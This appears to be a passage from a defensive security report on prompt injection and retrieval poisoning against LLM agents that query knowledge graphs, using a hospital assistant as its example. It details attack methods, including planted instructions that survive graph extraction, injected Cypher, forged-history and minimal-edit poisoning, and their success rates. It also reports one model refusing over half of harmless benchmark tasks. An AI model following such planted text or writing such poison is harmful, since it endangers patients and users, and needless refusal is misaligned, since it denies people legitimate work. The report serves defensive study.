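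LangChain's fix was a setting called allow_dangerous_requests, off by default, which a developer must turn on before the chain will start. This makes the developer acknowledge the risk, but the setting does not separate harmless queries from destructive ones. Keysight adds that the patch lets developers add their own validation. Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Leading to SQL Injection in GraphCypherQAChain* also recommends the opt-in setting, along with either cleaning the user's input or allowing only listed actions. Keysight places the patch in 0.2.19, but MITRE lists every version before 0.3.0 as affected, so 0.3.0 is the prudent minimum. LangChain's JavaScript edition had the same flaw, which OpenCVE's *Prompt Injection in langchain-ai/langchainjs Leading to SQL Injection* records as CVE-2024-7042.

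A similar flaw turned up in July 2026 in Langroid, another library for building agents. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2576* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, Langroid's Neo4j agent passed the model's Cypher queries straight to the database. Anyone who could influence the prompt, including through stored text that the agent read back, could read or destroy the whole graph. If the database account could also use certain add-on and administrative procedures, the attacker could reach the server's files and run commands on it. Langroid's developers had fixed this defect in their SQL agent in version 0.63.0, but did not fix it in the Neo4j agent until version 0.65.5, when they also repaired their agent for ArangoDB, another graph database.

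The LangChain flaw has a severity score of 4.9 out of 10 (medium), while the Langroid flaw has a score of 9.2 (critical). Part of the gap comes from different versions of the scoring system, but the LangChain score is also based on a difficult attack by someone with local access, and the Langroid score on an easy attack over a network. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-8309* rates the LangChain flaw low because the documentation already included advice to developers to restrict database access, and because the attacker needs an exposed endpoint that accepts user input. That rating would understate the risk to a hospital that opened its assistant to hundreds of staff under an account with full permissions.

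In the third case, the model supplied only part of the query. Graphiti, a library that gives agents a knowledge graph as memory, let a model search for nodes by entity type and pasted the type names it supplied into a Cypher query. GCVE's *GHSA-GG5M-55JJ-8M5G* (2026) explains that an attacker could use prompt injection to make the model supply a "name" that contained Cypher. The flaw, CVE-2026-32247, affected Graphiti when it used the Neo4j, FalkorDB or Neptune databases. With Kuzu, Graphiti sent the names as parameters, so the attack failed. Version 0.28.2 checks the names before using them.

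### How often do attacks on query-writing agents work?

The most relevant measurements come from ordinary databases. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six systems in which a language model analyses a database, including the commercial services Databricks Genie and BigQuery. They turned 14 attack techniques into 350 attacks and ran 3,075 tests. In one technique, query injection, the attacker plants SQL in a table cell or a column comment. The agent retrieves the text, and the model includes the planted SQL in its next query.

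All six systems in the study were open to at least five of the eight weaknesses, and each weakness appeared in at least three systems. One weakness was a shared database account, which lets a user ask the agent for tables that their own account cannot open. DataInterpreter, an open-source agent, looked safer than the rest mainly because it often failed to connect its task to the database.

These figures do not give a success rate for injected queries alone, because the eight weaknesses also include trust in false data and requests that waste computing time. The databases were also relational, and there appears to be no published measurement for Cypher or SPARQL. The results should carry over in part, since a graph's text fields are much like cells and column comments, and the model reads both as text. Cypher's relative rarity could hinder an attack if the model makes more mistakes in a harmful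 query, or help it if developers have fewer tools for checking the query.

### Instructions that survive extraction

An attacker who cannot talk to the assistant can still write something that its extractor will read. Suppose a journal article describes a new antibiotic and includes a sentence telling any AI system that reads it to prefer this drug. The extractor creates a node for the drug and copies the sentence into the node's description. Months later, a doctor asks about antibiotics, a query returns the node, and the ordering agent reads the sentence and follows it.

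Common graph designs leave room for prompt injection. *Text-Graph Synergy* (2026) prints the extraction prompt of its own graph-based RAG system, which instructs the model to give each entity's name, type and a short description based only on the source text. The model also writes a description of each relation. Keeping to the source text helps accuracy, but it also helps an attacker who wrote the source. When answering a question, graph systems often convert the retrieved nodes, relations and properties into sentences for the model, as *Graph-based Approaches and Functionalities in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes. Nothing in those sentences separates a stored fact from an injected instruction.

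Stored text can also lead to a harmful query. In an example from *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), an agent asked to summarise products reads a malicious product description and deletes a database table. A filter on the user's questions would have found nothing, because the user's request was harmless.

Extraction can stop some injections, because the extractor may leave a sentence out, or shorten or paraphrase it until it no longer works as an instruction. The nearest measurement suggests that this is not a dependable filter. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) planted injections in source documents and had models turn the documents into structured records for six industrial tasks, such as customs classification and hazard labelling. The injections succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%). Those meant to falsify the record succeeded most often, in 74% to 97% of trials depending on the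 task. Those meant to break the record's format or leak data succeeded in 61% to 71%.

A format check would catch many of the broken records, but a falsified record can have valid fields. The study measured whether an injection changed the extracted record, and it did not use a graph. A stored instruction also has to work on a second model, which should lower its chance of success on any one reading, but it is read many times. If the ordering agent follows it one time in twenty, and the readings are independent, the chance that it works at least once in twenty readings is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Invicti similarly says of the new OWASP list that an injection in a stored collection does not expire with the session and affects every later interaction that reads from it.

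### Which entries apply?

Existing ATLAS techniques and 2026 OWASP entries cover most of these attacks. The table lists those that fit each attack, and the matching is again this report's own synthesis.

| Attack | ATLAS | OWASP | New entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's question steers a query | Direct prompt injection (AML.T0051.000), AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | Prompt Injection (LLM01), Improper Output Handling (LLM10) | No |
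| A retrieved document steers a query | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001), AI Agent Tool Invocation | LLM01, LLM10 | No |
| An instruction waits in a name, label or comment | Indirect prompt injection, RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) | LLM01, LLM10 | Proposed sub-technique |
| Graph text imitates a separate record | False RAG Entry Injection (AML.T0071) | LLM01 | No, reinterpret |

LLM01 covers the attacker's influence over the model, and LLM10 covers the program that runs the model's query without checking it. A team that records only LLM01 may improve its prompts but leave the database account with permission to delete. LLM10 also applies to the extractor, because its output goes into the graph and then into another model's prompt.

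ATLAS also describes how attackers search for such flaws. In Call Chains (AML.T0084.003), an attacker looks through software frameworks for places where a user's input or a model's output leads to a command being run, then searches for applications that use them. An attacker would easily have found GraphCypherQAChain this way.

False RAG Entry Injection can affect a graph when a program flattens query results into text, because a node's description can then imitate a second record. Searching the graph for that record finds nothing, since it exists only as text inside the description. *False RAG Entry Injection*, a page in MITRE's D3FEND catalogue of defences, does not yet link the technique to any digital object that a defender could protect. As a defence, a program could send each record to the model in a structured format that escapes special characters, though the model may still misread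 the contents.

Of the attacks here, only the stored instruction may deserve its own sub-technique. It would fit naturally under AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080), next to Memory and Thread, with a name such as *Extracted Graph Text*. Deleting the malicious article does not remove the instruction, because the extractor has already copied it into one or more nodes and may have merged it with text from legitimate sources. The hospital has to find every description that drew on the article and rebuild it without that source, which the measures against ordinary prompt injection do not cover.

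The case for the proposal is not overwhelming. MITRE's description of RAG Poisoning already mentions prompt injections, and a team with good provenance records might clean the graph anyway. Even a Feasible rating in ATLAS would need a research result, and nobody appears to have published a test in which an instruction passed through graph extraction and then controlled a second model. The proposal should wait for that test, which would not be hard to run.

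### Restricting what a query can do

The simplest protection is to give the agent a read-only database account. LangChain's *GraphCypherQAChain* documentation recommends credentials limited to the permissions the task needs. In an earlier code change, *Add security warning to experimental `SQLDatabaseChain` class*, LangChain's developers said they preferred this to writing their own filter because the database enforces the rule itself, which is easier to set up correctly than anything they could add. The hospital's ordering agent never needs to change an allergy record, so a read-only account would have stopped the deletion that Keysight demonstrated.

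A read-only account can still read the wrong patient's record. If all staff share one account, the database cannot apply each person's rights, so the program has to pass the user's identity with the query. Read-only queries can also have side effects. Cypher's LOAD CSV command fetches a file from an address in the query, which could let an attacker send data out or reach internal servers. Langroid's fix blocks that command even in its read-only tool. The extractor needs write access, so a read-only account cannot protect the graph from its main source of untrusted text.

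Query templates restrict the agent further. A developer writes each query in advance, and the model chooses one and fills in the values. For allergies, the template might be:

```
MATCH (p:Patient {id: $patient})-[:HAS_ALLERGY_TO]->(c:DrugClass)
RETURN c.code
```

The program sends the patient number separately from the query, and the database treats it as a value whatever it contains. No instruction in the prompt can turn this query into a deletion. An injected instruction can still make the model supply another patient's number, so the program has to check that the number belongs to the patient whose record the doctor has open.

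Graphiti shows how a template can fail. Cypher has traditionally accepted parameters for values but not for labels such as Patient, so developers are tempted to paste labels into the query text. A program that needs variable labels should check them against a fixed list. The larger drawback of templates is their inflexibility. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* objects that developers would have to predict all the data that future tasks will need. This is a serious limit for a research tool, but less so for a prescribing assistant that runs the same few dozen queries thousands of times a day.

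When staff do need to ask free-form questions, a program can check the model's query before running it. A reliable check first parses the query, breaking the text into its grammatical parts. Searching the raw text for forbidden words goes wrong easily, because a drug name could contain the word "delete" and an attacker could reach the same result with a command missing from the list. Langroid's SQL agent rejects known dangerous patterns, parses the query and accepts only SELECT statements by default, then looks for dangerous functions in the parsed structure. The old graph agent searched its queries for words such as CREATE, but only to record that a database now existed, and did not block any of them.

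Parsing reveals what kind of operation a query performs, but not whether this doctor has a reason to read this record. A list of dangerous functions also needs updating whenever an administrator installs an add-on, because add-ons give the graph database new functions. For critical uses such as healthcare, *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) recommends that users review the queries a model writes and be able to override them. Few doctors can read Cypher, so the hospital would need a program other than the model to describe each query to them in plain language.

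### Keeping stored text away from the model

The ordering agent can still read a hostile description when its queries are restricted. The hospital can reduce that risk by storing facts in typed fields, which accept only a date, a number, or a code from a fixed list. The allergy template above returns a drug-class code from a field that accepts only five codes, so an attacker cannot fit an instruction into it. The program looks up the code's label in a reviewed copy of the ontology, and the words of the original note never reach the model.

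Attackers can still choose among the five codes. An injected extractor might record a severe allergy as mild, and both values are valid. Much of medicine also does not fit into codes, and a doctor who asks why the hospital recorded an allergy will want to see the sentence from 2019. The program can show the doctor that sentence without passing it to the ordering agent.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a related method for SQL agents, in which a model writes a program to query the database and process the results. No model reads the results, so an instruction in the database cannot influence one. A malicious user can still ask for harmful code, so the program needs to run in a sandbox, a closed environment with no access to other systems. The method suits counting, sorting and drawing charts, but it cannot summarise a clinical note, because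 a model would have to read the note.

### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is meant for tasks in which a model must read untrusted text. It separates control (which actions the agent takes and in what order) from the data those actions use. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks a security policy before every tool call.

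Suppose a doctor asks the ordering agent for an antibiotic for patient 17. The privileged model writes a plan to fetch the patient's allergies, find suitable drugs, check the warnings and draft an order. If a drug description contains an instruction to send patient records to an outside address, only the quarantined model reads it, and the plan has no step for sending anything. The quarantined model might still return the wrong drug. A policy could catch some of these errors by refusing an order whose drug name came from free text rather than from the hospital's approved list.

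CaMeL treats the user's requests as trusted, so it would not have stopped the attack on LangChain, in which the user asked for the deletion. To prevent such deletions, it needs to be combined with a restricted database account. Untrusted data can also influence which planned steps the agent takes. For example, if the plan is to order amoxicillin when the graph shows no allergy, a false fact in the graph can still cause the agent to order it.

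Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested the design on groups of agents in which a coordinating agent hands out work to others. Their benchmark, MultiAgentDojo, adapts an older one, AgentDojo. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each configuration, and the table gives the share that succeeded.

| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
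| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

Two older models account for nearly all the improvement. The newer ones resisted most of these attacks without help, although Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark looked like an attack. A fixed set of attacks probably also makes the models look more resistant than they are. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large exercise in which attackers adapted to their targets and had some success against every leading model. CaMeL's protection depends less on the model's judgment, which is the main reason to use it even with a strong model.

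On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for groups of agents, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write its plan before it sees any data. The researchers had to add a full description of what each tool returns before CaMeL could do reasonably well. A knowledge graph with a fixed schema already has much of that description, so the drop might be smaller there, but nobody seems to have measured it.

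The attacks that still succeeded all crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration where each agent ran CaMeL correctly, an attacker planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, and the user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent on Slack. The coordinating agent treated the database text as data, but then put the summary into a request to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also followed the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

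Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap with an extension called multi-CaMeL. Agents pass instructions and data to each other separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains anything derived from a tool's output. None of the benchmark's attacks succeeded, but the extension lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average. The tests used no security policies, so they measure how well the design protects an agent's choice of actions, but not how well it stops data from leaking through an action the plan allows.

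The hospital's extractor and ordering agent communicate only through the graph, sometimes years apart. If the graph stores only a value, an interpreter's record of where that value came from is lost. To use CaMeL across both components, the hospital would have to save that record as provenance with each triple and description, and return it with every query.

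## How does retrieval poisoning work on a knowledge graph?

Retrieval poisoning plants a false statement in material that a system will later look up. Unlike a prompt injection, the statement contains no instruction, so a filter that searches for commands won't detect it, and the model or reasoner uses it as it would a true one. An attacker can poison a graph through the documents it is built from or by writing to the stored graph directly. Both routes have worked in experiments. Average success rates range from about 11% to 100%, but much of that variation comes from differences in what the researchers measured.

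### Why attacks on plain text weaken in GraphRAG

Plain RAG retrieves the passages whose numerical representations are closest to the question's. In PoisonedRAG, the standard attack on such systems, the attacker writes a short passage that repeats the expected question and then gives a wrong answer. Repeating the question makes the passage a near-perfect match, so the system retrieves it.

GraphRAG makes poisoning harder at two points. While building the graph, the extractor may leave out the planted claim, and if true and false statements appear in the same chunk of text, it tends to write the accurate description. When answering a question, the system ranks relations partly by degree, the number of links their entities have. An entity that appears only in the attacker's passage has one or two links, while a well-known one such as penicillin may have hundreds, so the planted relation often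 ranks too low to reach the model.

In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the difference on four sets of about 300 questions, most of which required combining two facts. They planted five short passages for each question. The table also includes GragPoison, an attack they designed for graphs.

| Questions | PoisonedRAG on plain RAG | PoisonedRAG on GraphRAG | GragPoison on GraphRAG |
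|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MuSiQue) | 88.4% | 57.6% | 89.2% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 76.1% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 75.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% |

*KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop in attack success. PoisonedRAG succeeded 79.8% of the time on plain RAG, 40.1% on GraphRAG with local search and 10.7% with global search. Local search starts from the entities in the question and follows their links. Global search ranks summaries of communities, which are groups of closely linked entities. A few planted sentences can hardly change the summary of a large community.

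### How one relation affects many questions

The links that protect a graph also mean that several answers can depend on the same triple. Suppose staff ask how much of drug X to give a patient with kidney failure, whether drug X is safe with a medicine that damages the kidneys, and how often to test the patient's blood. All three answers depend on the triple (drug X, leaves body through, kidneys). If an attacker gets "kidneys" changed to "liver", all three answers can be wrong.

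GragPoison uses this idea. The attacker knows which questions to target and can add text to the source documents, but cannot see the documents, the graph or the models. The attacker uses a language model to guess which entities and relations each question needs, picks the relation that the most questions share, crosses those questions off and repeats until none are left. For each chosen relation, the attacker plants a rival one with a made-up explanation, for example that the old relation held until a certain date and then changed for a stated reason. More planted text links the entity in the rival relation to its neighbours, which raises that entity's degree and therefore its rank.

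By default, GragPoison used three versions of each false relation and five supporting entities, with at most 30 tokens (words or parts of words) in each text. When GPT-4o wrote the text, each false relation affected 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average, and GragPoison needed 105 to 133 tokens per question, compared with 138 to 165 for PoisonedRAG. *GraphRAG under Fire* says in its introduction that the attack uses 68% less text, but in the GPT-4o results for geography questions, it used 68% as much text, or 32% less.

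The supporting links had the largest effect, with three links raising the success rate by 40 to 60 percentage points compared with none. Leaving out the claim that the change was recent lowered the success rate by 18.3 points on average. The planted dates were later than the answering model's training data, so the model had no knowledge of that period to check them against.

In these tests, any wrong answer counted as a successful attack, even if GraphRAG would have got the question wrong without one. This probably did not inflate the results much, because the success rate was still 89.2% on MuSiQue and 73.8% on the medical questions when the answer had to match one the attacker had chosen.

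Several simple defences made little difference. Rewording the questions lowered the attack's success rate by at most 2.9 points, because a reworded question still leads to the same entities. Letting the model draw on its own knowledge lowered it by at most 5.8 points. Generating three answers and comparing their reasoning stopped roughly one attack in ten on the geography and medical questions but did not work on the cybersecurity questions.

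### Small edits to trusted text

An attacker who cannot add documents may still be able to edit existing ones, as anyone can on Wikipedia. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, tested two attacks that use such edits, one aimed at chosen questions and the other at the whole graph.

The Targeted Knowledge Poisoning Attack (TKPA) looks for the place where a small edit will have the most effect. It scores each community that contains the target entity:

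vulnerability = (1 + D)(1 + C) / log(1 + L)

D is the entity's degree within the community, C measures how often the entity lies on the shortest path between two other entities, and L is the length of the community's summary. A high score means that the entity is influential and its community has a short summary. The attacker then has a language model rewrite the most influential passages about that entity and its immediate neighbours.

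TKPA produced the intended wrong answer for 93.1% of the questions about *The Little Prince*, 89.5% of those about a Wikipedia article on the 2008 financial crisis, and 91.2% of those about an article on Japan's asset price bubble. Rewriting one passage worked 55.8% of the time, and rewriting three worked 91.2% of the time. Each text had only 20 to 30 questions, so a single answer would change a result by three to five points. The edits changed an average of 155 of the book's 94,496 words and 325 of the financial crisis article's 40,223. The smallest edit to the book changed 48 words.

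Wen and colleagues describe an attacker who cannot see the constructed graph, but the formula requires the graph's links and summaries. For a public article, the attacker could build a substitute graph from the same text. That would be much harder with a hospital's private notes. Chen and colleagues excluded both attacks from their comparison because, they said, the attacks require a full view of the database.

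The Universal Knowledge Poisoning Attack (UKPA) weakens the pronouns and names that an extractor uses to recognise that two sentences are about the same thing. It doesn't have to state anything false. If someone changed "he developed a rash" to "the individual developed a rash" in a letter about patient 17, a doctor would still understand it, but the extractor might create a new node for "the individual" and never connect the allergy to the patient.

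The UKPA attack changed 32 words in *The Little Prince* and 60 of 134,072 words in an article on the Russo-Ukrainian war, less than 0.05% of either text. GraphRAG's accuracy fell from 95% to 50%. The accuracy of LightRAG, a lighter system that searches both a graph and ordinary passages, fell from 90% to 45%. Replacing words with synonyms, without considering how sentences refer to each other, lowered accuracy only to 85% on both systems.

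Only 28% of the relations in GraphRAG's original graph of the war article remained after the article was edited. Some of that loss may be ordinary variation, since a language model can extract different graphs from the same text on different runs. The comparison did not include a second graph built from the unedited article to check for this. The drop in accuracy is better evidence of harm, although it was measured on a few dozen questions.

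### A forged history

Like GragPoison, KEPo (Knowledge Evolution Poison) presents the false fact as an update. The attacker asks the system a question and notes its correct answer, then writes a short history in which an early belief led to that answer and a recent discovery replaced it. In one example, based on real guidelines for rectal cancer, the planted text describes MRI and colonoscopy as standard practice to date, then cites an invented 2024 report favouring PET scans and genetic profiling.

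Chen and colleagues explain the effect with conditional perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds new text Y after existing text X:

C-PPL(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/n)

p is the probability that the model gives to the new text, and n is the text's length in tokens. A text that flatly contradicts a known fact is more surprising than one that starts from the fact and moves away from it in small steps. The extractor also links the gradual text to entities already in the graph. In a test on LightRAG with local search, removing the forged history lowered the attack's success rate on a set of questions about novels from 63.3% to 36.6%.

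KEPo needs about 100 words for each question. With local search, its average success rate was 72.2% against GraphRAG and 65.3% against LightRAG. With global search, the rates were 31.7% and 50.3%. Linking several planted histories added less than two points. Rewording questions, telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and scanning that text for suspicious commands each lowered success by less than one point. The last two defences target prompt injection, but a forged history contains no instructions, so these results do not show whether checking sources would work.

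False updates are especially dangerous in fields where rules change often. He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, planted invented amendments in a system that answers questions about UK building regulations. All 18 answers repeated the false amendment and stated that it had replaced the original rule. The automatic scoring still marked many answers correct because they mentioned the original value. A hospital would make the same mistake if it tested its assistant only by searching answers for the right dose, since an answer could mention that dose and then call it out of date.

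### Writing to the graph itself

Some attackers can add triples directly, without going through documents, because the public can edit large graphs such as Wikidata. *RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker who can see the whole graph and add a few triples per question, but cannot delete anything or see the models. Every new triple had to use entities and relations already in the graph, so a check for unfamiliar names would not detect them.

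In one example of the attack, a user asks which country *Manchester by the Sea* was filmed in. The graph connects the film to Manchester, Manchester to Massachusetts, and Massachusetts to the United States. The attacker adds one triple, (Manchester, city of, England), and the system answers "United Kingdom". The added triple is true of another Manchester, so a reviewer who read it on its own might approve it.

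The systems in the study retrieved at least one planted triple for over 90% of the attacked questions. According to He, however, the planted triples affected only about half of the answers for which the system retrieved them. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the models' own knowledge, which sometimes overrode a false triple. They also found that false triples more easily misled models that were better at reasoning over graphs.

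A logical reasoner has no such background knowledge. None of these experiments ran a reasoner on the poisoned graph, so attacks may succeed more often against a system such as the hospital's than these experiments found. But a reasoner might also stop some attacks, for example if an axiom states that no city lies in two countries. Changing those axioms is a separate problem.

Agents that query a graph through tools seem to trust it almost completely. Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle Poisoning*, planted false security claims in a graph of computer code with 42 million nodes. They tested nine models from three companies, 30 times each, with questions that directed the agent to the poisoned data. In all 269 valid trials, the agent accepted the false claims. Agents might accept them less often when asked open-ended questions, because they would first have to find the claims.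 The attack also requires write access to the graph, which is a strong assumption for a company's internal system.

An attacker with that access may not need to change any triples. *Hop-Decayed Influence* (2026) describes an attack on the extra structures that GraphRAG systems build to speed up retrieval, such as community summaries and ranking scores. Reviewing the triples would not reveal this attack, because it leaves them intact. Typical systems store the summaries as readable files and the scores in unprotected caches, and do not check either for tampering.

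Direct attacks on graphs are older than GraphRAG. Many earlier systems used graph embeddings, which represent each entity and relation as a list of numbers (a vector) so that a program can predict missing facts. In the simplest scheme, a triple is plausible if its vectors satisfy head + relation ≈ tail. For example, adding the vectors for amoxicillin and "treats" should give a point near the vector for pneumonia. A planted triple changes the vectors during training, so it can affect predictions about facts that the attacker never mentioned. A 2019 study of these embeddings showed that changing a few triples could significantly alter the predicted links.

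ROAR (Xi et al., 2023) extended this work to queries that require several steps of reasoning. Liang et al. describe it as hijacking chosen queries without affecting the others. They say it does not carry over to GraphRAG, in which language models read the entities and relations as text. Later attacks have therefore moved from vectors to source documents and readable triples. ROAR is still relevant to a hospital that uses embeddings to predict unknown drug interactions, because a prediction stored in the graph looks like any other fact.

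### Comparing the attacks

The attacks differ mainly in what the attacker can see and change.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | What the attacker changes | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| GragPoison | Target questions | Adds source text | 105–133 tokens per question with GPT-4o |
| KEPo | Target questions and the system's answers | Adds source text | About 100 words per question |
| TKPA | Source text and, in practice, a graph built from it | Edits source text | 155–334 words on average |
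| UKPA | Source text | Edits source text | 32 or 60 words in a whole text |
| Triple perturbation | The graph | Adds triples | A few per question |
| Oracle Poisoning | The graph | Edits the graph | Not comparable with the others |

For a hospital, KEPo and GragPoison are the most realistic of these attacks, because anyone who can publish an article in a journal that the extractor reads has enough access. Attacks on stored triples require an insider, a stolen account or a graph that outsiders can edit.

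Published success rates are a poor basis for ranking the attacks because they can vary widely between tests of the same attack. Liang and colleagues report that GragPoison succeeds 75.8% to 96.4% of the time on GraphRAG. Chen and colleagues rebuilt the attack and measured average success rates of 53.8% with GraphRAG's local search and 10.7% with its global search. A similar attack succeeded on 22 of 150 questions (14.7%) in He's test on LightRAG.

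These figures come from different tests. Liang and colleagues concentrated on local search, and their result is fairly close to Chen and colleagues' local search result on MuSiQue, the only question set both used (89.2% and 80.2%). Chen and colleagues also planted only one text per question. He's version left out the claim that the false fact was recent, which had been the most effective part of the cover story. The scoring was also stricter, and an answer counted as a successful attack only if it contained the attacker's value, omitted every correct value and was not a refusal. About half of the answers under attack lacked the correct value, so the 14.7% figure greatly understates how badly the system did.

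UKPA's fall in accuracy measures something different from the other results, because the attacker was not trying to produce a particular answer. The 100% in *Oracle Poisoning* comes from questions that led directly to the false data, and the attack did not have to get past an extractor. Most of the other experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, so their exact rates may not hold for current models.

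Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons across studies. Chen and colleagues found KEPo more effective on average than GragPoison against every graph system they tested. In He's experiment, PoisonedRAG-style text succeeded on 33 of 150 questions and the GragPoison-style attack on 22. Liang and colleagues found the opposite order, but the difference in He's experiment was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. So there is good evidence that attackers can poison GraphRAG through its documents, but not that attacks designed for graphs always beat simpler ones.

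### Which entries apply?

Most of these attacks fit existing entries, though some need reinterpretation. The matching is again a synthesis.

| Step or attack | ATLAS | OWASP | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out which documents the extractor reads | Gather RAG-Indexed Targets (AML.T0064) | None needed | Use as it stands |
| Writing text that the system will retrieve | Retrieval Content Crafting (AML.T0066) | Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05), Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM09) | Use as it stands |
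| Getting a false relation into the graph | RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) | LLM05 | Reinterpret |
| Planting false data that an agent's tool fetches | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099) | LLM05 | Reinterpret |
| Editing text so that one entity splits into several | RAG Poisoning | LLM05 | Proposed sub-technique |
| Poisoning graph embeddings | Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | LLM05, LLM09 | Reinterpret LLM09 |

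LLM05 applies to every attack that changes the stored knowledge. LLM09 applies to GraphRAG and LightRAG because both use numerical similarity to select relevant entities, and GragPoison's text exploits that. LLM09 does not cover exact lookups, such as a fixed Cypher query for patient 17's allergies, even though a false triple would still make that query return a wrong answer.

Several entries can describe stages of one attack. An attacker might learn from the assistant's citations that it reads a certain journal (AML.T0064), write an article that will match doctors' questions (AML.T0066), and get it published so that its claims enter the graph (AML.T0070). AML.T0099 becomes relevant when the ordering agent fetches the false triple with its query tool.

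Existing entries cover UKPA least well. All the facts may be true and come from the right source, yet the graph no longer connects them to the right entity. The sub-technique proposed earlier for false identity links could include this reverse case, in which an attacker prevents the system from making a correct link. The defence is again to check the links as well as the facts.

### Provenance for each triple

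If the system records provenance for each triple, it can give more weight to reliable sources or exclude unreliable ones. Liang and colleagues tested a simple version of this by giving each paragraph a trust score, 5 out of 5 for clean text and 3 out of 5 for questionable sources. GragPoison's success rate on MuSiQue fell from 89.2% to 45.7%, the best result of any defence in their study. But the researchers knew which sources to mark down, whereas a system without that knowledge might give a 5 to an attacker's article in a respected journal.

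The experiment by He used a stricter rule. The defender kept a list of approved documents with a hash of each one, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The system ranked passages from unlisted documents so low that they never reached the answering model. The success rate of the GragPoison-style attack fell from 15.7% to 2.3%, and the share of attacked questions with a correct answer rose from 42% to 86%. The system did not refuse any of those questions.

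The remaining attacks reached the model through the graph. LightRAG merges what several documents say about an entity into one description, without recording which document each part came from. He captured the full text that the model received for two of the successful attacks. In both, the false claim appeared in the merged descriptions but not in any passage.

A genuine amendment reached the system's answers in the same way. When He left it off the approved list, the system still answered 17 of 20 questions that depended on it, compared with 3 of 20 when the amendment was absent altogether. The filter had blocked its passages but not the descriptions the extractor had already written from it. The hospital would therefore have to check documents before the extractor reads them. It could also keep a separate description for each source and combine them only when someone asks a question, so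 that removing a bad article would remove everything taken from it. The community summaries need the same treatment.

Provenance records are less effective against TKPA and UKPA because the edited text comes from the trusted source. The record has to identify the exact version of the document as well as its title.

### Why counting sources can fail

A natural safeguard is to accept a claim only if several sources support it. This works if the sources make their mistakes independently, but one attacker can publish under many names.

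Suppose a drug handbook and a national guideline say drugs A and B are dangerous together, while five journal articles say they are safe together. The hospital assumes that each source is right 80% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that both answers are equally likely at the start. Each source then multiplies the odds for its claim by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The five articles outnumber the two references by three, so the odds that the combination is safe are 4³, or 64 to 1.

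Now suppose that one person wrote all five articles. They should count as one source at most, and the result changes completely.

| How the hospital counts the articles | Sources for "safe" | Sources for "dangerous" | Probability of "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| As five independent sources | 5 | 2 | 98.5% |
| As one source | 1 | 2 | 20% |
| As worthless | 0 | 2 | 5.9% |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, but the first row relies on the false assumption that the articles are independent. Raising the threshold does not solve the problem, because an attacker facing a six-source rule only has to write a sixth article. Honest sources can also depend on each other, as when five reviews all rely on one flawed trial. If the extractor misreads the same phrase in five documents, the graph will show five sources for a claim that none of them makes.

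GraphRAG ranks relations by the number of links. GragPoison exploits this by adding supporting relations, each of which gives the false entity more links that the attacker controls.

RobustRAG, a defence for plain RAG, splits the retrieved passages into groups, gets an answer from each and combines the answers, so that a few bad passages cannot decide the result. Liang and colleagues say that such methods do not transfer directly to GraphRAG, because its context mixes entities, relations, summaries and passages. RobustRAG also depends on the bad passages being a minority, and an attacker with enough articles could prevent that.

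Independent confirmation works better if the hospital names the confirming sources in advance. For example, it could accept a change to a drug interaction only if both the national regulator and the hospital's own drug handbook confirm it. The attacker can still write any number of articles, but none of them would count as confirmation.

Patient records need a different rule. The 2019 note may be the only source for patient 17's allergy, so requiring a second source could discard a true and important fact. A single note could be enough to add an allergy, with the approval step suggested earlier required only to remove one. False allergies would still be recorded and might deny patients the best drug, but that is usually less dangerous than a missing warning.

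### Looking for unusual text and unusual links

Anomaly detection that examines only wording has done badly. Liang and colleagues tested whether perplexity, a measure of how predictable text is to a language model, could separate planted text from clean text. For text written by GPT-4o, perplexity did barely better than guessing. For text from a smaller Llama model, catching 80% of the planted text meant wrongly flagging 60% of the clean text.

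Wen and colleagues found the same with TKPA and UKPA. They scored three detectors with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of edits found. A perfect detector scores 1, and none of the three scored above 0.13. One detector compared the meaning of the original and edited text, but UKPA's edits preserve most of the meaning.

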